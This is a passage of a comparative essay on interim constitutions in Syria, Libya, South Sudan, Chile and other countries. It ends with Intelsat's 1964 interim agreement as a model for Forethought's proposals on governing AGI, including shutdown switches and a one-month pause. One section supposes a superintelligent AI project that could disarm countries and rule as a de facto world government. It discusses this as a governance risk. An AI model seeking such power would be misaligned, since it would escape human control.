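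By late November there was still no official announcement of a drafting committee or a timetable, despite earlier statements that a committee would be formed, according to ANHA's *Syria’s permanent constitution* (2026). ANHA is a news agency close to the Kurdish movement in the northeast, which has objected to the Declaration from the start, but its account matches Cordone's. Preparations for elections have moved a little faster. The UN and the Syrian government had begun discussing them by October, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report.

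Twenty months is a third of the transition, though Syria has some legitimate reasons for being slow. About 5.5 million Syrians were still displaced in October, and many lack identity papers. The Straits Times' *New Syrian Parliament meets for first time in Damascus* (2026) reports that Sharaa told the new parliament he supports general elections once infrastructure and documentation allow. Displacement makes a referendum difficult, but the government could still announce who will write the draft.

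### The advantage of not finishing

A final constitution might reduce the powers of a politician who holds office under an interim one, and the election that follows might remove him. Sudan's generals faced a scheduled handover and staged a coup, but an office-holder with no such date can avoid these risks by letting time pass, without breaking any promise.

A leader's rivals often do not press him to complete a permanent constitution, because he may be the one who writes it. An interim text that both sides dislike can be safer for them than a permanent one that only his side likes.

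This can trap two sides even when a settlement would make the country better off. Suppose two rival governments each control half of a divided state worth 100, so each has 50. A final constitution and an election would reunite the state and raise its worth to 120, and the winner would control all of it. If the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72. The weaker side can expect only 48, so it refuses, even though the two sides together would gain 20.

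Suppose the constitution guarantees the loser 30, perhaps through a fixed share of oil revenue and control of some regional offices. The winner gets 90. The weaker side can now expect 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54, and the stronger side 66, so both should agree. But the commitment problem applies here too, and with no court or army that both sides trust, the weaker side may reasonably treat the guarantee as worthless.

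Libya fits this account best, since the two chambers have had to agree before any vote could take place. Their members have an even stronger reason to wait than the example suggests, because a new parliament would end their terms whichever side won. A deal that is good for the east or the west can therefore still be bad for the members who have to approve it. The House has sat since 2014, and the High Council of State grew out of a body elected in 2012. The UN's approach in August 2026, which brought the executive in Tripoli and Haftar's command into the same talks, may have worked partly because it gave the chambers less control.

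In South Sudan, both sides had power to protect while the unity government lasted. Kiir kept a constitution that gives the president wide powers. Machar was first vice-president and his party held ministries, though he insisted that the permanent constitution come before the vote. Kiir's government has now tried to hold the election without the permanent constitution, so fear of voters cannot be its only reason for delay. An incumbent who expects to win can accept an election but still prefer to keep the interim text, because he will govern under it afterwards.

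Nobody in Syria can block a constitution that Sharaa wants, so the delay is his choice or his government's, and it may help him. The Syrian Democratic Forces, the Kurdish-led army that controlled much of the northeast, announced their dissolution in August 2026, after an agreement on joining the state. Kurdish leaders will therefore enter any later talks on the constitution without an army of their own. Waiting also weakened Nepal's Madhesis and Janajatis. ANHA's *Syria’s path to permanent constitution* (2026) lists ethnic and linguistic pluralism among the questions still open, and the Kurds will find it harder to win concessions on it by pressure than they would have in 2025.

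None of this proves what any leader intends. War, poverty and displacement would have slowed the drafting in all three countries even if politicians had been eager to finish. But the incentive explains better than these hardships do why work stopped when it could have continued, as in Libya, which had a complete draft but held no vote on it.

### When an unfinished text is better

Some people would still choose delay over a constitution that one side forces through. Hanna Lerner, a political scientist who has studied Israel, India and Ireland, argues that deeply divided societies can do better by leaving their hardest questions vague or postponing them. A final text has to decide whose language, religion or region the state favours, and groups that lose on these questions may then reject the state as well. Most Sunni Arab voters rejected Iraq's hurried constitution, for example.

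Libya's draft could have had a similar effect. A 2018 referendum would have been held in a country with two governments, after the Amazigh had boycotted the drafting, and armed groups on the losing side could have ignored the result. The 2011 Declaration has many faults, but both camps still amend it and argue from it, so it gives them a common legal language for negotiating. Nepal's long delay ended in a constitution that the former rebels accepted.

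In South Sudan, some people who want a final constitution still think the country cannot wait for one before it votes. In allAfrica's *South Sudan's First Elections Won't Be Perfect* (2026), Jan Pospisil, who studies peace processes, warns that another delay could be riskier than an imperfect election. The government has since delayed the election again.

The case for delaying a final constitution depends heavily on how well the interim text limits the government. Provisional constitutions worked well in Hungary for two decades and in West Germany for four, because voters could replace the government and a court could overrule it. South Sudan has never held a national election, Libya has not held one since 2014, and Syria's president chose both the court and a third of the parliament. Delay does much more harm in such conditions, because those in power face few limits.

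So a fair election under the interim text could do more good than a hurried final constitution. Libya's agreement of August 2026 makes sense for this reason, provided the vote happens. The case is weaker in South Sudan because Kiir's main rival is on trial and there is little competition. Anita Kiki Gbeho, the head of the UN mission, told the Security Council on 10 November that the SPLM was holding primaries across the country but the other registered parties were doing little. She wanted the election to be "a milestone in the transition, not its conclusion".

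## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the answers to the five questions for all thirteen countries. Its last column gives the time between the adoption of the first text and the final approval of its successor.

| Country | Who wrote the first text | What it bound | Who wrote the second | Who could enforce the limits | Default rule | Time to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
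| West Germany | Delegates of the state parliaments, under Allied review | Institutions | Nobody | The Allies, later the Constitutional Court | Text stays in force | Never replaced |
| Poland | Round table, then the parliament of 1991 | Institutions, and seats in one parliament | Elected parliament, then voters | Rival parties | Text stays in force | 8 years |
| Hungary | Round table | Institutions | One party with two-thirds of parliament | Nobody | Text stays in force | 21 years |
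| South Africa | Negotiators from many parties | Procedure and 34 principles | Elected assembly | Constitutional Court | Expert panel, referendum, new assembly | 3 years |
| East Timor | UN administrator | Procedure | Elected assembly | UN administrator | None | 2½ years |
| Afghanistan | Four groups at UN-led talks | Timetable, parts of the 1964 constitution | Commission, president's cabinet, grand assembly | Nobody | None | 2 years |
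| Iraq | Occupation authority and Kurdish parties | Timetable, veto for three provinces | Party leaders | Voters, the United States | New election, new draft | 19 months |
| Egypt | The generals | Order of steps | Assembly chosen by parliament; after the coup, an appointed committee | The generals, the courts | None | 21 months, then 34 |
| Tunisia | The elected assembly | Procedure | The same assembly | Mediators | Referendum after two failed votes | 2 years |
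| Nepal | Seven parties and the Maoists | Procedure, later a republic and federalism | Two elected assemblies | Supreme Court, in part | Assembly lapses | Nearly 9 years |
| Libya | Rebel council | Timetable | Elected drafters, whose text never reached the voters | Nobody | None | None after 15 years |
| South Sudan | Ruling party's committee | Institutions | Nobody yet | Parties to the peace agreement | Text stays in force | None after 15 years |
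| Syria | President's committee | Institutions | Nobody named | Nobody | None | None after nearly 21 months |

Six of the thirteen cases missed a deadline for the second stage: East Timor, Iraq, Tunisia, Nepal, Libya and South Sudan. Quick processes did not reliably turn out better or worse than slow ones. Egypt, Iraq and Afghanistan finished their first attempts within about two years and fared badly, but East Timor took only a little longer and its constitution has lasted. Hungary waited two decades, and one party then wrote its constitution.

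### What the counts can show

Zulueta-Fülscher's 2015 study for International IDEA is still the most useful count of interim constitutions. She found thirty adopted since 1990: nineteen in Africa, six in Asia and five in Europe. Twenty came from countries affected by armed conflict. By September 2015, eighteen had led to a final constitution, three had led to another interim one, and nine were still in force. Eight of the thirteen countries in the table are on her list.

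Her average of about three and a half years covers only the 21 interim constitutions that had ended. By her dates, the nine that had not ended had already lasted nearly six years on average, although Eritrea's 23 years account for much of that. Libya's and South Sudan's have since lasted another eleven years. She also left out Hungary because its provisional text had in effect become permanent, and that rule excludes the interim constitutions that last longest.

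Later data sets are larger but measure different things. International IDEA's *Database on Constitution-Building Processes in Fragile Settings* records more than 200 details about each process in conflict-affected countries since 2001, and two researchers code every case. It includes only processes that ended in a new, amended or restored constitution, so it omits talks that collapsed. Countries have continued to adopt interim texts. Syria adopted one in March 2025, and ConstitutionNet's *Interim Arrangements* notes that Niger installed a transitional council under an interim charter that summer. Abebe and colleagues report that more countries were working on constitutional reform in 2025 than in 2024, but that leaders increasingly used it to concentrate power.

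These numbers cannot show that staging causes success or failure, because countries do not adopt it at random. Zulueta-Fülscher observes that policymakers often adopt it because circumstances leave them no alternative. People who can agree on a final constitution at the outset do not need an interim one.

Suppose twenty countries at war adopt interim constitutions, and this raises their chance of lasting peace from 20 to 30 percent. Another twenty countries, already at peace, write a final constitution straight away, and 80 percent of them stay at peace. The first group has six successes and the second has sixteen, so staging looks harmful even though it helped. The high rate of relapse into fighting among Zulueta-Fülscher's conflict-affected countries is therefore weak evidence against interim constitutions. Differences between countries can also make staging look better than it is. The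 full model that Arato recommends tends to appear where neither side can defeat the other, and that balance may protect democracy whatever procedure people follow.

Timing also makes it hard to credit interim constitutions with reducing violence. In Somalia, battle deaths fell from about 8,000 in 1991 to none in 2004, the year of its first interim constitution. Most of that fall must have come before the text existed, and by 2012 deaths were back above 2,000. Zulueta-Fülscher, who gives the figures, does not claim that the constitution caused the drop.

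More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, collected information on how countries adopted 460 of the 806 national constitutions promulgated between 1789 and 2005. They suspected that the rules founders work under have effects, but admitted that nobody could say with authority what those effects were or how large.

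### What survives from the first text

The best-supported pattern is that interim institutions tend to last. Zulueta-Fülscher compared the 21 interim texts that had a successor with the texts that followed them. The form of the state and the system of government rarely changed, while parliaments and courts tended to expand. Seven countries that began with one chamber of parliament ended with two. Nine of the interim texts already provided for a constitutional court or something similar, six more countries added one later, and only Rwanda abolished one.

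She draws on the legal scholar Ozan Varol, who explains stickiness partly by habits of mind, such as a preference for the status quo and a tendency to judge every proposal against whatever came first. However, final constitutions are sticky too. She cites an estimate by Zachary Elkins and colleagues that constitutions match their predecessors on about 81 percent of the points compared. That figure probably overstates how much survives when a country replaces its constitution, because it also covers amendments, which leave most of a text unchanged. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that interim texts are unusually sticky. It is safer to conclude that calling a constitution "interim" does little to make it easier to change.

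Institutions with people working in them usually survive into the final constitution. South Africa kept its provinces and its Constitutional Court, and Afghanistan kept the centralised state of 1964. Promises to a group last while the group can insist on them. Nepal's Madhesis and indigenous peoples lost much of what they had won in 2007 and 2008 once they could no longer force the large parties to listen. A rule that has caused visible trouble may also be dropped, as Poland's rule on consulting the president about ministers was. Negotiators who want a provision to last would therefore do well to create an office along with it.

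### Four explanations

Success here means that a country completed the second stage and its main rivals then kept competing under the new constitution instead of overthrowing it. Poland, South Africa and East Timor clearly pass. Nepal passes with reservations, and Tunisia passed for seven years. West Germany and Hungary did well for decades without a second stage.

One explanation is that the first stage worked where it set binding principles and gave somebody the power to enforce them. South Africa is the only one of the thirteen cases where a court could reject the final text for breaking agreed principles. Poland fits this explanation worst, because its Round Table set no principles for a final constitution and gave no court power over one, yet the 1997 constitution survived eight years of government by a party that wanted a very different state. Principles also need an enforcer the parties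 trust, and Egypt's parties did not trust the generals. Court-enforced principles do explain well what happened to particular clauses, such as those on South Africa's provinces.

A balance of power that lasts until the second stage explains more of the cases. In South Africa the ANC still needed other parties' consent in 1996. In Hungary the balance of 1989 had disappeared by 2010, and in South Sudan it ended when Kiir's government put Machar on trial. *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer 2018), a comparative study of constitution-making, adds some support with its finding that liberal democracy gains most when several political forces cooperate on the text. But parties cooperate mostly when they have to, so the finding may partly reflect the balance of power itself.

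Libya fits the pattern least well. Its two camps have been deadlocked since 2014, and although neither can dictate the text, this balance has not given them a reason to finish a constitution. East Timor fits poorly for the opposite reason. Fretilin wrote the constitution almost alone, yet its rivals have accepted and used it.

The third candidate is a clear default rule. About a third of the interim constitutions Zulueta-Fülscher studied set no deadline, and a fifth of the deadlines that were set had expired. Except for Nepal, the countries that missed their deadlines were still in conflict or soon returned to it, though war is as likely to cause a missed deadline as to result from one. In five countries in the table (West Germany, Poland, Hungary, Libya and South Sudan), the first text stayed in force until somebody replaced it, or has done so in practice. Of these, only Poland then produced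 a final constitution written by more than one party.

Iraq fits this explanation worst. Its default, a new election, was clearer than any except South Africa's, but it would have hurt only the parties in charge of the drafting, so they hurried instead of compromising. In South Africa, all the negotiators dreaded the default. Whether a default would hurt all the negotiators seems to matter more than how clear it is.

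Most advisers recommend an inclusive first stage, and they usually cite Afghanistan and Iraq as warnings against exclusion. Hungary fits this advice worst, because taking part in the broad talks of 1989 did not stop Fidesz from writing the final constitution alone. Tunisia excluded the old ruling party and still reached a constitution that nearly the whole assembly supported.

The balance of power explains the most, partly because the other three factors depend on it. A court can hold an assembly to agreed principles if ignoring the court would be too risky for the assembly's majority, and a default rule puts pressure only on people who might lose by it. But the four factors occur together so often that thirteen cases are too few to separate their effects. South Africa had all four, so writers can cite it in support of almost any of them.

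### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile is a recent test of whether rules agreed in advance can bind drafters. It had no interim constitution, because Pinochet's much-amended 1980 text stayed in force throughout, but it did split the work between two groups. In November 2019, after weeks of mass protest and riots, most of the parties in Congress agreed on a procedure. Voters would first decide whether they wanted a new constitution. If they did, an elected convention would have a year to write one by two-thirds majorities. The Supreme Court could hear complaints about breaches of procedure, and voters would accept or reject the final draft.

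In October 2020, 78.31 percent of Chilean voters chose to start drafting a new constitution. On 4 September 2022, 61.89 percent rejected the convention's draft on a turnout of 85.86 percent, according to *How do constitution-making processes fail?* (2023). Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, so many of those who voted on the draft had not voted in 2020.

Chilton, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Constitution-Making*, used this process to ask when limits on drafters work. They distinguish three types:

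- Substantive constraints limit what the text may contain.
- Procedural constraints govern how the drafters work, as Chile's two-thirds rule did.
- Institutional constraints protect the rest of the state from the drafters, for instance by forbidding them to close parliament.

A survey experiment in Chile before the 2022 vote found that most respondents supported constraints on the drafters in the abstract. Most also supported a proposal to nationalise the mines that broke those constraints. If voters approve of limits in general but drop them when they like a policy, drafters can ignore the limits with little fear of voters. The same researchers then did fieldwork in Chile and found that political parties had enforced the constraints by reining in convention members who wanted to disregard them.

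This fits the older cases well. The ANC, the National Party and their members all had to deal with each other again after 1996. A party expects to remain in parliament and can punish a member who embarrasses it, while an independent elected once, for one task, has less to lose. But the evidence comes from one country, and the survey asked about a single popular policy. People might defend a constraint more firmly if breaking it threatened something they valued.

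Parties kept the convention within its rules, but they could not get it to write a text that voters wanted. *How not to write a constitution* attributes the failure to the control of the convention by independents without a party, the right's exceptionally small number of seats, and the very public and decentralised drafting. The two-thirds rule should have forced a compromise, but the right held fewer than a third of the seats and so had no veto.

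For a second attempt in 2023, Congress tightened the limits. It fixed twelve principles, assigned the first draft to appointed experts, and set up a panel of jurists to reject clauses that broke the principles. This time right-wing parties won enough seats on the elected Constitutional Council to pass clauses without the left. In December about 56 percent of voters rejected that text too.

That result was unusual, since voters mostly approve new constitutions put to them. *Gambling on the Constitution* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge varying packages of policies so that researchers can measure how much each policy matters. Most voters disliked a clause protecting unborn life, which would probably have restricted access to abortion. They generally supported other provisions, but this clause was pivotal.

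In Chile, a two-thirds rule and a set of enforceable principles did not stop either side from writing mainly for its own supporters, and voters rejected both drafts. In Elster's terms, the downstream constraint (the referendum) was more effective than the upstream ones (the drafting rules), but Chile ended four years of work without a new constitution. It could tolerate that outcome because the old constitution still functioned. In Egypt, a no vote in 2012 or 2014 would have left the country under rule by decree.

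### Staged founding or an ordinary parliament

Andrew Arato had already discussed Chile in a 2015 article, *Beyond the Alternative Reform or Revolution*. He thought his staged model was not especially likely to be adopted there but could be especially valuable. He conceded the selection problem but held that people in countries without a stalemate could still learn from the model's principles of legitimacy, provided they also copied the order of its steps.

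Partlett, a constitutional scholar based in Australia, has nearly the opposite worry. He examined constitution-making in 21 post-communist countries and concluded that special bodies and referendums, which are supposed to raise politics above party interest, mostly helped leaders get around their opponents. In Russia in 1993, parliament would not give President Boris Yeltsin the constitution he wanted. After winning a referendum on whether voters had confidence in him, Yeltsin claimed to speak for the people and appointed a convention that produced a text with a very strong presidency. In Armenia in 1995, the president banned the main opposition party and jailed several of its leaders before holding a referendum. His constitution passed with the votes of 37 percent of the electorate.

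Partlett thinks ordinary legislatures did better because no single faction could control them. In his view, drafters who had to bargain wrote fairer rules because they could not be sure what position they would be in afterwards. He would involve the public at the end, through a referendum on a text that parliament has already agreed. In Estonia, one of his examples, the 1992 referendum was valid only if turnout exceeded half, so supporters had to campaign. Turnout was 66 percent, and 91 percent of voters approved.

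His evidence is narrower than his thesis. He acknowledges that post-communist Europe had no specially elected constitution-making bodies, so his case against special assemblies rests mainly on Yeltsin's, which was appointed. He shows convincingly that presidents who can bypass a parliament will do so, but such presidents may already have been strong enough to get their way by other means. Estonia's sixty drafters were themselves a special body, and half of them came from an unofficial congress that the independence movement had elected.

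Hungary is a difficult case for both Arato and Partlett. It followed Arato's sequence closely and kept constitution-making in its ordinary parliament, yet it ended up with the Fundamental Law of 2011. Partlett argues that Hungarians had no moment at which the public took part. An observer warned in 1993 that the "bashful" way of proclaiming the 1989 constitution had reduced respect for it, and Orbán could later dismiss it as a communist relic. That may have made it easier for him to replace, but his two-thirds majority would have been enough anyway.

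Partlett and Arato disagree less than they appear to. Both reject the sovereign assembly, want the parties to bargain under existing law, and admire Poland's process. The bodies they prefer also overlap. In Ginsburg and colleagues' data, a legislature acting as constitution-maker took part in 192 of the 460 processes and a separate constituent assembly in 117. Another 26 involved an assembly that also passed ordinary laws, as South Africa's and Nepal's did. Both writers can cite South Africa, Partlett to support using parliaments and Arato to support making constitutions in stages.

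The cases in the table suggest that the kind of body that writes the constitution matters less than whether one party can control it. The Brotherhood and its allies dominated a special assembly in Egypt, and Fidesz dominated an ordinary parliament in Hungary. Parties had to compromise in both Tunisia's special assembly and Poland's ordinary parliament. If that is right, the election law deserves more of the negotiators' attention than the choice between an assembly and a parliament. Arato can fairly reply that his first stage is meant to settle the election law before anyone knows who will win.

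Other critics doubt that any founding can meet the standards a theory sets for it. In *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* (2023), the Chilean scholar Sergio Verdugo criticizes the idea that the people have unlimited power to make a constitution. He argues that the good democratic conditions its defenders require are improbable in a crisis, and that a country that has them does not need so radical an idea. Verdugo counts Arato's model among the alternatives, but a weaker version of his argument applies to it too, because parties who can hold a fair round table already have much of what the round table is meant to produce.

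Horowitz (2006), in *Constitution-Making*, points out that most people who write a constitution have never done it before, and that they are thinking of the last disaster or of some admired foreign model. Outsiders' help is often less useful than it looks, and the most relevant experience may lie in a distant country that nobody involved knows about. He is therefore sceptical of general recipes, including the standard advice to follow one uniform process that puts openness and public participation above everything else.

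The record of public participation gives him some support. Martin's *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, a study of 300 constitution-making processes between 1974 and 2021, finds that 40.3 percent included public consultation and argues that politicians use it to gain advantage in their own contests for power. South Africa's two million submissions changed little in the text, and Chilean voters rejected the draft written by their unusually open convention.

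Horowitz's doubts apply equally to Arato's sequence, Partlett's parliaments and international advisers' checklists. They are weaker against warnings about particular mistakes that a drafter in any country could check for, such as Hungary's unprotected four-fifths rule.

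## Intelsat and the proposals for interim governance of advanced AI

Governments have also used two stages to create international organisations. In 1964 the United States and its allies set up Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under an interim agreement that they promised to renegotiate. Forethought, a small research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has proposed an arrangement modelled on Intelsat. A few governments would develop AI together under an interim treaty and settle the permanent terms later.

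### The interim agreement of 1964

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States soon led in satellites that relay telephone calls and television. President Kennedy wanted a success in the space race and a network that would spread American influence in poorer countries. His government also feared that, without government action, AT&T, which handled almost all American international calls, would build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), allies had put no substantial pressure on the United States to share the project, and the government had no serious plan for how to share it.

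American officials kept the talks small and avoided the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Governments began signing on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

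Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member had votes equal to its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on estimated telephone traffic. The United States had 61 percent (Forethought gives 60.1), Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Every member's share would shrink in proportion as others joined, but the newcomers could hold no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent.

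The United States held a majority and could have won any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still divided after 60 days on a satellite type, budget, contract or launch needed for the first global system, the extra requirement fell to 8.5. Those three allies could then supply the votes, so Europe could not block the project indefinitely. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

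Comsat, an American company, also managed the system's daily work. In return, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position later. The Americans cared most about early choices, above all the type of satellite, and they got the geostationary satellites they wanted. These stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

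The promise was more detailed than most of the national timetables in this history. The committee that ran Intelsat had to submit a report on permanent arrangements, "fully representative of all shades of opinion", by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to keep Intelsat's aims, leave membership open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), protect existing investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. The interim agreement would stay in force until a new one replaced it, which favoured the United States.

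### The talks of 1969 to 1971

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. American policy was to keep a single global system. The Office of Telecommunications Management had set out this policy two months earlier in a draft staff report, *United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite Technology* (1968). The Europeans wanted the right to launch regional satellites, and most members wanted Intelsat to stop depending on an American company.

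The first head of the American delegation thought the negotiations would need only one session. Abbott Washburn, who took over the delegation at the end of 1969, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that they took 27 months. Japan and Australia made the breakthrough in 1970 with a compromise package. In May 1971, 73 of the 79 members approved the final text, none opposed it and four abstained, according to the American Presidency Project. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) contains the new terms.

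| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent at first, never below about 50.6 | No more than 40 percent on the board |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some subjects after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Assembly of all members | None | One vote per country, mainly on general policy |
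| Management | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The United States lost its automatic veto on the board, which had about twenty governors. With 40 percent of the votes, it could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but a decision could also pass with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three other governors to join it to block a decision.

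The United States could have blocked these terms, because the new agreement needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares, and the other members did not hold enough shares without it. Washburn said Comsat's managers accepted that change was inevitable as membership grew, from the 19 countries on the original list to 79 by the end of the talks. Traffic was also growing faster elsewhere, so the American share would have fallen anyway. Comsat kept the management contract for six more years and had a chance of work after that. Washburn had negotiated the deal and had reason to present it well, but he recalled that Comsat's chairman seemed to take it as a personal defeat.

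By then the Americans also had most of what they had wanted from the interim period. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its purpose was partly to win friends abroad, and the United States would have undermined that by keeping control against the wishes of most members. The concession on separate systems later suited American companies. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival system, but its findings were only recommendations. When American regulators approved private competitors in 1985, Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat objected. Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

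### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Here AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. MacAskill compares a project run by a group of mostly democratic countries with three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a project run by the United Nations. He tentatively prefers the coalition because he thinks it would limit any one country's power better than an American project and be more feasible than a UN one.

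MacAskill acknowledges that the arrangement would be unusual, that its bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the group's work on the subject as closer to work in progress, from a line of research the group does not currently plan to pursue. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. He published them partly because a sudden change in political opinion might lead governments to set up such a project in a hurry.

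The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced computer chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. Shares would be divided as follows:

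| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The eight other founders together | 15 percent |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 percent, half split equally and half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 percent |

Countries would be in good standing if they did not train very large AI models without the project's permission and did not attack its members. They would get access to some of the project's AI, be able to trade in AI products, and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be excluded from AI-related trade. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree to get approval before training any model that uses more than 10²⁷ calculations.

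The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company, releasing a model, and setting limits on the principles the AI follows, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person.

The rule about founders matters because companies would get no votes with their shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the count left out their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. That is more than two-thirds of the votes, so only the founders' rule would give its allies a say. MacAskill includes the rule in his summary of the plan but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

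MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, with no counterpart in Intelsat, against the United States taking over the project. Half the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut them all down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each trained model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it without the consent of two-thirds of them.

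The preamble to MacAskill's draft treaty makes it interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, and a committee of experts would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The Intelsat agreement of 1964 specified who had to report and which government had to call the conference, set principles for the definitive arrangements, and kept the interim terms in force until those arrangements took effect. MacAskill's draft gives only the deadline. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto a replacement made by amendment.

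### Whether the bargain would work again

MacAskill thinks the United States could gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from such a project. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project. He admits these threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. If American leaders instead expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, the project's main attraction would be sharing the cost.

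The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on how power would change over time. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it expected to lose. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead is growing may be less willing to do so. If AGI speeds up the research of whoever has it, the United States could be far stronger five years after signing an agreement than when it signed. It may also depend less on its allies if it builds its own chip industry or acquires enough chips, and their threat to withhold equipment would then be ineffective.

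Other differences between AGI and satellites could make an arrangement like Intelsat harder or easier to reach. AGI would have much more military value than commercial satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. Private companies lead its development, while the American government had built much of the early satellite technology. However, the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers for AI more than it depended on anyone for satellites. The potential gains are also so large that a small share might satisfy many countries.

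### The case for an interim arrangement

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the group would want such a treaty to be temporary. The project that first builds AGI has to choose the principles the AI follows, and its governing board would probably make the final decision. If the AI then rapidly became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would then be a world government in practice, although nobody had set it up as one.

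Nobody yet knows how to write the rules such a board would need. Forethought argues that people will design a better world government after thinking about it for longer, with the help of AGI and superintelligence. It therefore recommends a time-limited structure with a binding agreement to renegotiate, as Intelsat had. Forethought claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes interim terms more attractive, and it does not weigh every other consideration.

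The voting rules are another reason to renegotiate. Forethought wants each country's votes fixed so that no country can gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. But it concedes that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations change.

Later designers would probably know more, since they would have seen what the technology does and many of today's disputes about it would be settled. It is less certain that their AI would give them impartial help, because it would follow principles chosen by the board they were meant to replace. As the project gains power, renegotiation also becomes more important but harder for anyone outside the board to insist on. The shutdown switches and divided models are meant to address this problem, but they protect only the founding countries.

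### A convention when progress speeds up

MacAskill's other proposal would settle much less in advance. Forethought posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of technology driven by AI. MacAskill compares its possible scale to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but thinks it could take months or a few years. The plan has four steps:

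1. Governments agree on a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. Tests of AI ability, investment figures and economic data would guide a panel of leading experts, who would decide when the world had crossed it.
2. The United States commits in advance to stop developing the most advanced AI for one month once that happens.
3. It holds a convention during that month. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not steal models or commit similar aggression.
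4. The delegates draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation, such as limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police.

The timing of the threshold matters most. It has to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting, but before any one country is much stronger than the rest, so that others can still bargain. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say anyway, and compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says Americans wrote almost entirely.

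He lists seven objections to his plan and answers each:

| Objection | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| The plan is only a sketch, and the League of Nations and the UN turned out weak | Western countries are now closely allied and stronger than their rivals, and narrower treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have worked better |
| The leading country would gain more by racing ahead | A pause lowers the risk of theft, supply cuts or attack, and leaders may fear the upheaval themselves |
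| Leaders who see the explosion coming will act anyway, and others will not pause | Campaigners can help more leaders to see it coming |
| The United States will soon be too strong for the treaties to bind it | It may keep its word, and the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as joint AI development |
| The plan suits only a medium-speed explosion | He thinks this speed most likely, and the pause could start automatically if events move faster |
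| The leader may be only a few months ahead, so a month could cost too much | He expects a sufficient lead, but admits that the plan might fail here |
| Countries that are behind get another month to steal models | They would gain more by taking part in the convention |

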